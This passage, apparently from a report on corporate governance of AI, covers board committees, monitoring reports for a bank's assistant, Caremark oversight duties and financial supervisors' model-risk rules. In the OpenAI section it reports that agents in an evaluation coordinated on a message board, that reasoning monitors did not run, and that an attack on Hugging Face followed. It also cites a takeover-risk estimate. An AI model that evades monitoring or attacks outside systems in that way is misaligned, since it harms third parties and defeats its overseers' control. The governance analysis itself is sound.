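Senior management runs the controls. It chooses the software and staff, names an owner for each system and each alarm, pays for repairs, and reports the results truthfully, including the embarrassing ones. Bafus and colleagues divide responsibility in much the same way, leaving individual AI systems to management and asking directors to confirm that each system has an owner, that someone monitors it, and that employees have a way to raise problems.

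*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that only the board oversees senior management's decisions, and that without that oversight executives can pursue short-term performance and ignore risks. For example, an executive whose bonus depends on launching a card-freezing tool is badly placed to decide whether to delay it.

The boundary between overseeing and managing is harder to see when something goes wrong. Suppose a board committee learns that the assistant gets 6% of loan questions wrong. The committee can demand an error rate below 2% by December, order the bank to stop using the assistant for loan questions until then, or ask internal audit to check the figure. If the directors start rewriting the assistant's instructions, they are managing, and nobody above them will check whether the new wording works. A reasonable rule is that directors set the result and the date,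 and executives choose the method. The board should break this rule if executives refuse to disconnect an assistant that is leaking account balances, and it should then consider whether to replace them.

AI tools may make the boundary between board oversight and management harder to keep. A director can use one to look for gaps in the board papers or compare the company with its competitors, and so depend less on management. Bafus and colleagues warn that directors with their own data may start to second-guess operational decisions, and that papers uploaded to an outside tool may lose confidentiality or legal privilege.

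### Choosing a committee and writing its charter

A company can assign oversight of AI to the full board or to a committee. The full board hears everything but has little time for any one system. The audit committee has the advantage of already meeting auditors privately, but it must also review the accounts and often cybersecurity. A risk committee is used to setting limits and asking who has exceeded them. A technology committee may understand the systems better, but it may also have approved the spending on them. A dedicated safety committee makes most sense for a company whose main product is AI.

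The bank's risk committee is probably the best choice for the assistant, as long as the audit committee also sees internal audit's findings. Whichever committee a board picks, its written charter should settle these points:

- which AI systems the committee oversees, including those still in testing
- who reports to it, how often, and how soon after a severe incident
- who appoints, pays and can dismiss the head of internal audit
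- whether the committee can hire its own advisers at the company's expense
- whether it can delay a launch or withdraw a system already in use
- who must agree before a withdrawn system goes back into use

Several people should be able to switch the assistant off, and fewer should be able to switch it back on, because an unnecessary outage does far less harm than a leak. At the bank, the head of the product team disconnected the assistant from account records in September without asking anyone. The charter could require the committee's chair to agree before the bank reconnects it.

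Internal auditors normally report to the audit committee. The chief executive can approve their travel expenses, but the committee should set the head auditor's bonus. If the chief executive set it, the head auditor would have the same reason to soften bad news as an outside auditor who fears losing a client.

Boards also need some expertise, though most of the useful questions about a monitoring report require no knowledge of how a language model works. One director who knows AI well can help, but the others may simply defer to that person, and the board loses the knowledge when that director leaves. The bank could pay an outside adviser who reports only to the committee. It could also take the directors through one real failure each year, from the customer's first message to the repair.

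### A year's calendar

A committee that meets quarterly could divide up the year like this:

| Meeting | Main business, besides the quarterly report |
|---|---|
| January | Approve the risk limits, the inventory of AI systems, the monitoring plan and internal audit's plan |
| April | Choose the outside auditor and fix the fee; review the committee's own charter and skills |
| July | Approve the scope of the August audit; rehearse withdrawing the assistant at short notice |
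| October | Hear the outside auditor's opinion; decide what to do about severe findings |

The committee should meet privately with the internal auditors at each of its meetings, and with the outside auditor whenever that auditor reports. If private sessions happen only on request, asking for one signals to the executives that something is wrong.

The committee's chair should hear about a severe failure or a regulator's inquiry the same day, rather than at the next meeting. If the developer plans to replace the model between meetings, executives should tell the chair beforehand what test results would make them postpone the switch.

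### Two reports on the same quarter

Suppose the bank's risk committee meets on 15 October to review the assistant's third-quarter performance. Management could send it either of the two one-page reports below, which use invented figures. Directors should distrust reports like the first. The last column gives a question for a director to ask and is not part of the report.

| Measure | Target | Result | Status | Question |
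|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without an early disclosure | 99.9% | 99.995% | Green | In how many did someone ask for account details? |
| Correct answers about fees and loans | 98% | 98.3% | Green | Which subject did worse? |
| Average time to close an audit finding | 30 days | 12 days | Green | How old are the findings still open? |
| Card freezes that staff reversed | Below 5% | 0.3% | Green | Do staff still check them? |
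| Average response to an urgent alarm | 1 hour | 53 minutes | Green | What was the longest wait? |
| Outside audit | Complete by 30 September | Complete | Green | What did the auditor conclude? |

Every figure in this report is correct. The bank divided the 14 early disclosures it knew of, 12 in August and 2 in September, by all 300,000 conversations in the quarter. Nobody had looked for disclosures in the 240,000 conversations that took place in the phone app. The board's limit applies only to conversations in which someone asks for account details, and by that measure the website's August rate was three times the limit.

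The other averages are misleading in a similar way. Staff checked 1,300 answers about fees and found 13 wrong (1%), and checked 200 answers about loans and found 12 wrong (6%). The combined error rate, 25 in 1,500, meets the target because most of the answers checked were about fees. The 12-day average covers four minor findings that the bank had closed and leaves out two severe ones that were still open. The response to 29 of the 30 alarms took 15 minutes on average, and the response to the other took 19 hours.

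A better report on the same quarter would put the bad news first:

| Part of the report | Contents | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needed | Should the assistant keep its access to account records before the auditor has retested the phrase that defeated the identity check? | Why did the bank reconnect it on 1 October without that test? |
| Limits breached | Early disclosures in August: 3 per 1,000 requests (limit 1). Wrong answers about loans: 6% (limit 2%). Card freezes reversed: 6 of 2,000, or 0.3% (expected range 0.5% to 5%) | How long did each problem last before anyone noticed? |
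| Overdue repairs | Keeping a record of who approves changes to the instructions: due 30 September, now 15 days late. Owner: release manager | What is holding this up, and who can edit the instructions meanwhile? |
| Incidents | 14 early disclosures; the bank has notified the customers. On 3 September, staff took 19 hours to respond to an alarm about one of them | Why did nobody disconnect the assistant until the auditor called a week later? |
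| Reliability of monitoring | Internal audit planted 50 failures, and the software flagged 41 | How many real disclosures has it probably missed? |
| Not tested | Identity checks in the phone app; website conversations in July; the card-freezing tool | Which of these worries internal audit most, and when will someone test it? |
| Changes ahead | The developer will replace the model in November | What test result would make the bank refuse the new version? |

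The second report will be less pleasant to discuss, but it gives the directors something to decide and shows them which figures to doubt. For example, the software missed some of the planted failures, so the September count of two may be too low.

Management can still shape a report like this by leaving items out of the "not tested" row, which is the hardest part for a director to check. Internal audit should therefore write that row, or at least send the committee its own list. The report should also use the same limits every quarter, with any change marked.

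### What boards disclose

Most evidence on how boards behave comes from proxy statements, which US listed companies send to shareholders before annual meetings. ISS-Corporate (2024), in *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI*, counted such disclosures by S&P 500 companies in statements filed from September 2022. Disclosure has since become much more common at the largest companies. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026), written for the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, found that 54% of S&P 100 companies disclosed board oversight in their 2025 statements. Of those, 63% had assigned this oversight to a committee and the rest to the full board.

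Smaller companies disclose board oversight of AI far less often than the S&P 100. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) examined 3,048 US companies using data from January 2026 and found that 245, or 8%, disclosed it. If ISS counted in the same way as Glass Lewis, and its total includes the 54 S&P 100 companies that Glass Lewis counted, the rate among the others was only about 6.5%.

EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* covers 80 of the Fortune 100 companies that had filed by the end of July 2025. Forty percent said at least one committee oversaw AI, up from 11% a year earlier. The audit committee was the most common choice, at 21% of companies, but 25% used another committee, and a few used both. Committees other than audit were more likely to have AI oversight in their charters, and companies tended to describe those committees' work on AI more fully. This suggests that some boards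 have simply added AI to the audit committee's existing duties.

Of the 80 companies, 9% mentioned how often management reports on AI to the board or a committee, compared with 99% for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure was already 44% in 2019, so AI disclosure is at an earlier stage than cybersecurity disclosure was then.

The wording of the statements also varies. According to Wenger, Meta's 2025 statement gives its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversight of "artificial intelligence development and implementation", along with content, young users and other matters. Citigroup's technology committee reviews "information from management" about its policies and practices on generative AI. At Lockheed Martin, the full board keeps "primary oversight", while three committees handle AI in the accounts, in classified programmes and in the training of developers. None of the passages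 Wenger quotes mentions an independent audit of AI or a power to stop a system. A charter may still contain such a power, but a shareholder can't tell from the proxy statement.

Directors with AI experience are still rare. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, found that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited such experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022, but only 5% of all directors had it. The Conference Board, a business research group, found AI expertise among 2.7% of S&P 500 directors in 2025. These counts depend on what companies call experience, which, according to EY, ranges from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Henderson and Smith also report that 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 10% in 2018.

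Surveys are weaker evidence because executives are judging their own companies, but even so, the results are modest. *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) summarises the Conference Board's survey of 130 executives, in which only 23% rated their boards as highly literate in AI. About half said their company had a central AI council or steering committee, and 12% reported no formal coordination of AI.

All these figures measure what companies disclose. A board may oversee AI carefully without disclosing it, or disclose a committee that spends little time on the subject. But in 2025, 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk, so investors can fairly ask companies that disclose no oversight who is monitoring that risk.

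### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Board oversight varies widely among AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on whether a board risk committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, and the other nine 10% or less. The scores are based on what companies promise in their published safety policies, which may differ from what their boards do.

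OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee in 2024. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Its other members then were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 strengthened the committee's legal position. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require the company to reduce risks and can halt the release of a model. When making safety decisions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders'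 profits. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay "two times", and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging, but notes that the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

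It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's agents had been using their message board since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI has acknowledged that the software that monitors its models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. A committee that met quarterly would have met at most once between the first messages and the attack.

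The attack also happened before release, whereas the committee's two known formal interventions both delayed model releases. Its remit extends to development, and it is overseeing OpenAI's investigation of the attack. But the power to stop a launch is little use if the dangerous decisions come months earlier and nobody tells the committee about them.

Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A few part-time directors can't examine a large AI developer by themselves, even with strong legal powers. They need people who can read internal records and warn them between meetings.

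The committee's independence is also open to doubt because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee who joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation made Christiano a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo and two OpenAI executives held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. A director with personal interests in the company's growth is less independent than one without them, though this does not show that D'Angelo's judgment on safety was poor.

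Christiano has publicly criticised the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think AI companies, including OpenAI, were on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of AI labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". His presence makes the committee less likely to hear only management's view. He is one member, though, and he asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

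### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, by contrast, an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that let them elect one of five directors at first, then two, and later three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

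Anthropic announced in 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of its board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. The board also includes two of the company's founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei.

The Trust can advise Anthropic's leaders, but its main power is over who sits on the board. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the model could be released before they did. The trustees are known to have used their power only to appoint directors. At OpenAI, by contrast, the committee can intervene directly in a release.

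Anthropic's board approves the safety policy and receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company a low score partly because it had no designated risk committee in late 2025. The White House Accord now commits all signatories, including Anthropic, to set one up.

The trustees' lack of a financial stake makes them more independent than most directors. But existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined. The latest appointment it has announced, in January 2026, was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. So it is unclear how much the Trust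 could do in a serious dispute with both the founders and the investors.

OpenAI's committee has the more useful power for overseeing a particular model, and the Trust seems better protected from financial pressure. A company could have both. In either case, outsiders would learn more if the company published how often the body met, what it asked for, and whether management complied.

### Guidance written for directors

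Three professional guides cover much of this topic. The US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) published *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom* in 2024. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) and the University of Technology Sydney produced *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* the same year. ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard from 2022, is for the governing body of any organisation that uses AI.

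Under all three, the board remains accountable for the company's use of AI, even when managers or suppliers do the work. They differ mainly in how practical they are. The ISO standard builds on an older cycle for governing information technology, in which the board evaluates how the organisation uses a technology, directs that use and monitors the results. It is useful for deciding what the board must answer for, but it doesn't specify which committee the bank should use or what a quarterly report should contain.

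The AICD guide divides AI governance into eight elements, including roles, skills, controls, and monitoring and reporting, and gives directors questions to ask about them. The NACD report covers technology in general. It is strongest on the boundary between board and management, where it recommends that companies settle which technology decisions belong to each. It also recommends clear measures that directors can follow.

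Law firms and advocacy groups have added shorter guides. WilmerHale's *Board Oversight And Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a four-step playbook for boards published by EqualAI, a nonprofit. The steps are to assess how the company uses AI, set up oversight, adopt procedures for managing the risks, and encourage teams to pursue AI's opportunities. The last step reflects boards' interest in the benefits of AI, and a committee that hears about savings and failures in the same meeting may spend more time on the savings.

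The bank could start with the AICD's questions and use the NACD's approach to divide decisions between directors and executives. It would still have to set its own limits. A board can't learn from a general guide whether one early disclosure per 1,000 requests is acceptable, because that depends on what a stranger could do with a customer's balance and what the bank has promised its customers.

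## The legal duties of directors, officers and regulated firms to monitor

Directors who never ask whether the bank's assistant stays within the limit they set may be breaking the law as well as managing badly. Delaware law applies to many American companies, including the roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 that are incorporated there. It requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems and to act on warnings. This duty is fairly easy to meet and hard for shareholders to enforce. Financial supervisors are more specific about what boards and senior managers should do.

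### Two ways to breach the duty of oversight

The duty takes its name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the payments. This was a derivative suit, brought on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but his opinion set out when directors could be liable.

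They can breach the duty either by making no real attempt to set up a system that would bring serious problems to their attention, or by having such a system and consciously failing to monitor it or ignoring its warnings.

Shareholders who sue directors for failing in their oversight must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job; carelessness is not enough. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed this and placed oversight under the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care. This matters because most Delaware companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but the law doesn't let them do the same for disloyalty. The bank in that case, AmSouth, had paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. The directors still won because AmSouth had a reporting programme that kept the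 board informed.

At the bank in the earlier example, the board would risk the first kind of breach if it never arranged to receive any reports on a system handling customers' accounts. A committee would risk the second if it learned in September about the phrase that defeats the identity check and knowingly let the assistant run unrepaired for months. Directors who accepted management's flattering quarterly report without asking about the denominators would probably be careless at worst.

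### Ice cream and aircraft

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of claim easier to bring. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 in which three people died. Managers had received test results showing listeria in its plants, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report such results to it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors could not leave managers to decide what the board would hear about it.

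Two years later the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose 737 MAX planes had crashed twice, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board received no regular safety reports, and that it failed to act after the first crash, according to a guide to AI and the duty of oversight by Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank. The suit ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements ever in a derivative case, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026).

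After the two crashes, Boeing overhauled its oversight of aircraft safety. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*, the directors created a safety committee of independent members with relevant expertise, a new safety organisation reported to that committee, and managers presented safety risks at every board meeting. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug came off a Boeing aircraft in mid-air, and shareholders sued again. On 13 August 2026, Justice Morgan Zurn, who had let the earlier suit go ahead, dismissed the new one in full. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley note that the dismissal was "with prejudice", so the plaintiffs cannot file the same claims again.

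The safety committee had not prevented the accident, but the duty requires only a good-faith effort. A board that sets up proper monitoring of an AI system therefore has considerable legal protection even if the system later fails badly. Critics could fairly object that a board might get the same protection from a committee that meets regularly but achieves little.

### Officers

Officers also owe this duty. In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery ruled that the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had owed a duty of oversight. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own areas and to report serious warnings upwards. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem.

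Officers may be more exposed to liability over AI than directors because they see the warnings first. The bank's chief risk officer would be responsible for knowing whether anyone monitors the assistant, and the chief technology officer for reporting that its logs had stopped arriving. In Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight*, the officers' job is to make sure that such information reaches the board, not to guarantee that the technology works. Meson gives the example of a compliance chief who certifies that a monitoring programme exists without checking that it functions.

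Like directors, officers are liable for failures of oversight only if they acted in bad faith, and most are responsible only for their own area. The head of human resources would not normally be liable for missing a fault in the credit model, but might be for ignoring reports that a hiring tool was rejecting women unlawfully.

### Why plaintiffs rarely win

Chancellor Allen called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Most such suits fail before any witness testifies. Before suing, shareholders must normally ask the board to bring the claim itself, unless they show that asking would be futile because too many directors could not judge the request impartially. They must also state specific facts from which a court could infer bad faith.

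They look for those facts in the company's records, which Delaware law lets them inspect if they have a proper purpose. Since a 2025 amendment, they can usually get only formal records, such as minutes and papers sent to the board. A board that discussed the assistant for an hour may therefore appear not to have discussed it at all if the minutes don't mention it. Minutes that record a severe finding but no decision about it also help a plaintiff.

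The Court of Chancery has let some oversight claims proceed. In September 2025 it refused to dismiss claims in a case about the drug company Teligent, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). In January 2026 it let shareholders proceed against another company's directors and chief executive over sexual misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026).

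Trials are rarer still. Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025 over an $8 billion claim about users' privacy, and settled on the second day. The Blue Bell trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably win, although their testimony raised doubts about whether the company had any real system for reporting warnings. Since a case can last a decade and cost a great deal even if the directors win, the duty affects boards more than the number of judgments suggests.

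### Is AI a mission-critical risk?

Meson argues that the decision to build or deploy AI is itself "a Caremark event", and that directors' exposure begins before anyone switches the system on. He adds that the duty grows with the system's importance, and that boards almost certainly need to oversee AI directly if it makes credit decisions, screens job applicants or looks for money laundering.

Matera argues more cautiously in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI changes the evidence of good faith but not the legal standard. In his view, directors don't need to understand how a language model works, but they should know where the company relies on AI for something central, who is responsible for it, and how they would find out if it failed.

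He also identifies a kind of warning that older cases rarely involved, which is a sign that the monitoring itself is broken. Many companies now use AI to look for fraud or sort internal complaints, so a faulty model may stop a problem from reaching the board. Although directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received, they can ignore signs that the model is failing, such as a sudden fall in alerts while regulators' inquiries are rising. If a bank's software flags half as many suspicious payments as last year, the directors should ask whether crime has fallen or the software has stopped working.

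The case for treating AI as mission-critical is strongest for companies whose main product is AI. OpenAI's for-profit company is a Delaware corporation, and the safety of its models is about as central to its business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. After the attack on Hugging Face, a shareholder might ask whether staff had to tell the board's safety committee about the suspicious activity they noticed in June. If no such requirement existed, the omission would resemble Blue Bell's. But OpenAI, unlike Blue Bell, had a committee and regular briefings, so a court might well decide that it had a flawed oversight system rather than none.

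### Breaking the law and taking a business risk

The strongest oversight claims involve companies that broke the law or endangered people in a heavily regulated business. Courts are much less willing to hold directors liable for failing to foresee an ordinary business loss. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have seen the warning signs in the market for risky mortgages. Shareholders elect directors to judge business risk, and directors who feared being sued over every loss would take too few risks.

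Two suits over hacking are the closest parallels to a suit over AI. One followed Marriott's 2018 disclosure that hackers had broken into a reservation system holding records of up to 500 million guests. The Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity had become a critical risk for companies, but dismissed the suit in 2021 because the board had received regular reports and hired outside experts, and the plaintiffs had not shown that directors knowingly let the company break the law.

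The SolarWinds board had a weaker record. Hackers hid malicious code in a software update that went to as many as 18,000 customers. The plaintiffs alleged that the full board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The court dismissed this suit too, in 2022, because the plaintiffs had not shown bad faith. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, although their reporting was poor. The judge also doubted that the duty should extend to business risks where the company itself had broken no law, particularly when criminals had caused the harm.

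These rulings would affect AI cases differently, depending on what went wrong:

| Failure at the bank | Legal character | Strength of an oversight claim |
|---|---|---|
| The board learns that a hiring tool unlawfully rejects women, and keeps using it | The bank is knowingly breaking the law | Strongest |
| Fraudsters trick the assistant into revealing balances, and the board orders a repair | Possible breach of privacy law, but the directors responded | Weak |
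| The credit model underestimates defaults, and the bank loses money | Business risk | Very weak |

As governments pass more laws on monitoring AI, more AI failures will also be legal violations. A board that ignored a missing audit would be in a worse position if a statute required the audit than if the company had only promised it under the White House Accord.

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In a related earlier suit, a shareholder alleged that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent company from centralising customer data to train AI. Law360 (2024) reported that the court dismissed the suit because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue would have been futile.

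Meson's claim that every AI purchase triggers personal exposure therefore seems too strong. Buying a tool that summarises meetings does not create a risk that the board must monitor. For a frontier developer, or a bank that relies on AI to detect money laundering, the only prudent reading of *Marchand* is that the board must oversee the AI directly. Even then, a plaintiff would probably lose unless the directors had done almost nothing.

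### Relying on experts and auditors

Directors can't check every report themselves, and section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects them when they rely in good faith on company records or on information from officers, employees, board committees and outside experts. For an outside expert, the directors must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's professional competence, and the expert must have been selected with reasonable care.

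An outside auditor of an AI system can qualify. In a 2000 case about Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways in which a plaintiff could defeat this defence, and several are easy to picture at the bank:

- The directors never read the auditor's report, so they did not in fact rely on it.
- They used it for a question the auditor was not competent to answer, such as asking a firm that only tests models about the bank's controls.
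- An executive picked the auditor without checking its experience or its ties to the bank.
- The problem was so obvious that the directors should have considered it whatever the auditor told them.

Directors also can't rely on an audit for anything the auditor didn't examine. The August report covers identity checks on the website, so it doesn't protect the directors with respect to the phone app. It also becomes a poor basis for reliance once the developer replaces the model in November. Matera says reliance must be informed and boards should reassess it periodically, because the law does not protect "blind reliance".

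An unfavourable audit makes the directors' position harder. Once the auditor has told the committee that the bank's claim is false, the committee has been warned and can't cite the auditor's expertise as a reason for doing nothing. Avoiding audits would still be a poor strategy for a mission-critical system, though some boards might be tempted, because a board with no source of information risks the first kind of breach.

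The statute protects directors who rely on people and on company records, so a director who asks a chatbot whether the assistant is safe cannot count on protection. It is also less clear how far officers may rely on others, because the statute refers only to directors.

### American banks after SR 11-7

Bank supervisors can act before shareholders prove bad faith. From 2011, the main American guidance on models was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under the letter, supervisors expected the board and senior management to set up a framework for managing model risk, and banks to review each model at least once a year. Many guides for directors, including Meson's, still treat it as current.

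On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no specific duties for boards and lets each bank decide when to review its models. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a bank's conventional credit model but not its generative AI assistant.

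The guidance still describes "effective challenge" as critical review by people with enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the bank to get something changed. If a junior analyst correctly warns that a credit model is failing and everyone ignores the warning, that isn't effective challenge. Under the guidance, banks would generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, they should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

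After validation, the bank should keep comparing the model's predictions with what happened, and may need to adjust or rebuild the model if the predictions become less accurate. Internal auditors would generally judge whether the validation was rigorous rather than repeat it. The same principles apply to a supplier's model, even if the supplier won't reveal its code or data.

The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank's failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in "unsafe or unsound" practices.

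When the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change, the agencies also planned to request information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. In the autumn, the OCC gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a presidential order. The framework's 16 components include performance monitoring, accountability and internal audit (OCC, 2026). Examiners are to consider who monitors a system and whether there is evidence that its controls still work.

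The framework ranks systems by the harm they could do rather than by how advanced they are. A simple program that can start payments may pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, the bank's assistant deserved closer supervision once it could freeze cards. But the framework gives examiners points to consider rather than rules for banks, and it does not require a bank to set a separate limit for AI risk.

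Supervisors may also criticise banks less often. On 27 August the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule on unsafe practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices that a bank must fix a problem. OCC (2026) said its accompanying changes would focus supervisors on the most significant risks. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for such criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). The concern seems reasonable, since a weakness in monitoring is easiest to fix before it causes serious losses.

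### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The United Kingdom's rules are the clearest about who is responsible. The 2023 statement SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, has applied since 17 May 2024 to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The board approves the bank's framework for model risk, and the bank must make a named senior manager accountable for it. People independent of a model's developers must validate it, and the bank must keep monitoring its performance. The statement's definition of a model is probably broad enough to cover a chatbot.

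The named manager also comes under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. Regulators approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, without having to prove bad faith, for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in the job.

In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its main supplier adequately, including by checking the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A manager who accepts a developer's assurance that a new AI model will behave like the old one, without checking it, could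 face similar criticism.

Canada's banking supervisor published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. It applies to banks, insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI. The guideline requires each model to have an owner and separates the people who develop the model from those who review and approve it. E-23 is more detailed than SS1/23 about individual models, but Canada has no equivalent of the British regime for fining senior managers.

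The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and the authority expects boards and senior managers to set risk limits and clear lines of accountability (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, 2026). Institutions must also manage AI risks throughout a system's life, including risks from suppliers (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). The authority plans to consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

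Institutions should meet two sections of the guidelines by 7 October 2027 and two more a year later. The earlier draft covered oversight and risk-management systems first, then controls throughout each AI system's life and staff skills, according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. If the final text keeps that order, boards will have to organise their oversight a year before all the controls must be in place.

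| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | E-23 | Guidelines on AI risk |
| Status | In force since April 2026 | In force since May 2024 | Takes effect in May 2027 | Takes effect in October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Does it cover the assistant? | No, but the OCC's framework for examiners does | Probably, at banks within its scope | Yes | Yes |
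| Named responsibility | Clear roles, but no required executive | A senior manager for the whole framework | An owner for each model | Board and senior managers, with clear accountabilities |
| Independent validation | "Effective challenge", usually before first use | By people independent of the developers | By reviewers separate from the developers | Part of managing risk over the system's life |
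| Ongoing monitoring | As often as the model's importance warrants | Required for models in use | Required throughout the model's life | Part of managing risk over the system's life |
| Possible sanctions | Action over unlawful or unsafe practices | Action against the bank; fines or bans for managers | Closer supervision and orders to the institution | A worse risk assessment by the supervisor |

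An international bank could save effort by using one inventory and one set of monitoring records for all four supervisors. It would do best to follow the British practice of naming one senior manager everywhere, even where no rule requires it, so that any supervisor, auditor or director with a question about the assistant knows whom to ask.

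## Laws that require audits or monitoring of AI systems

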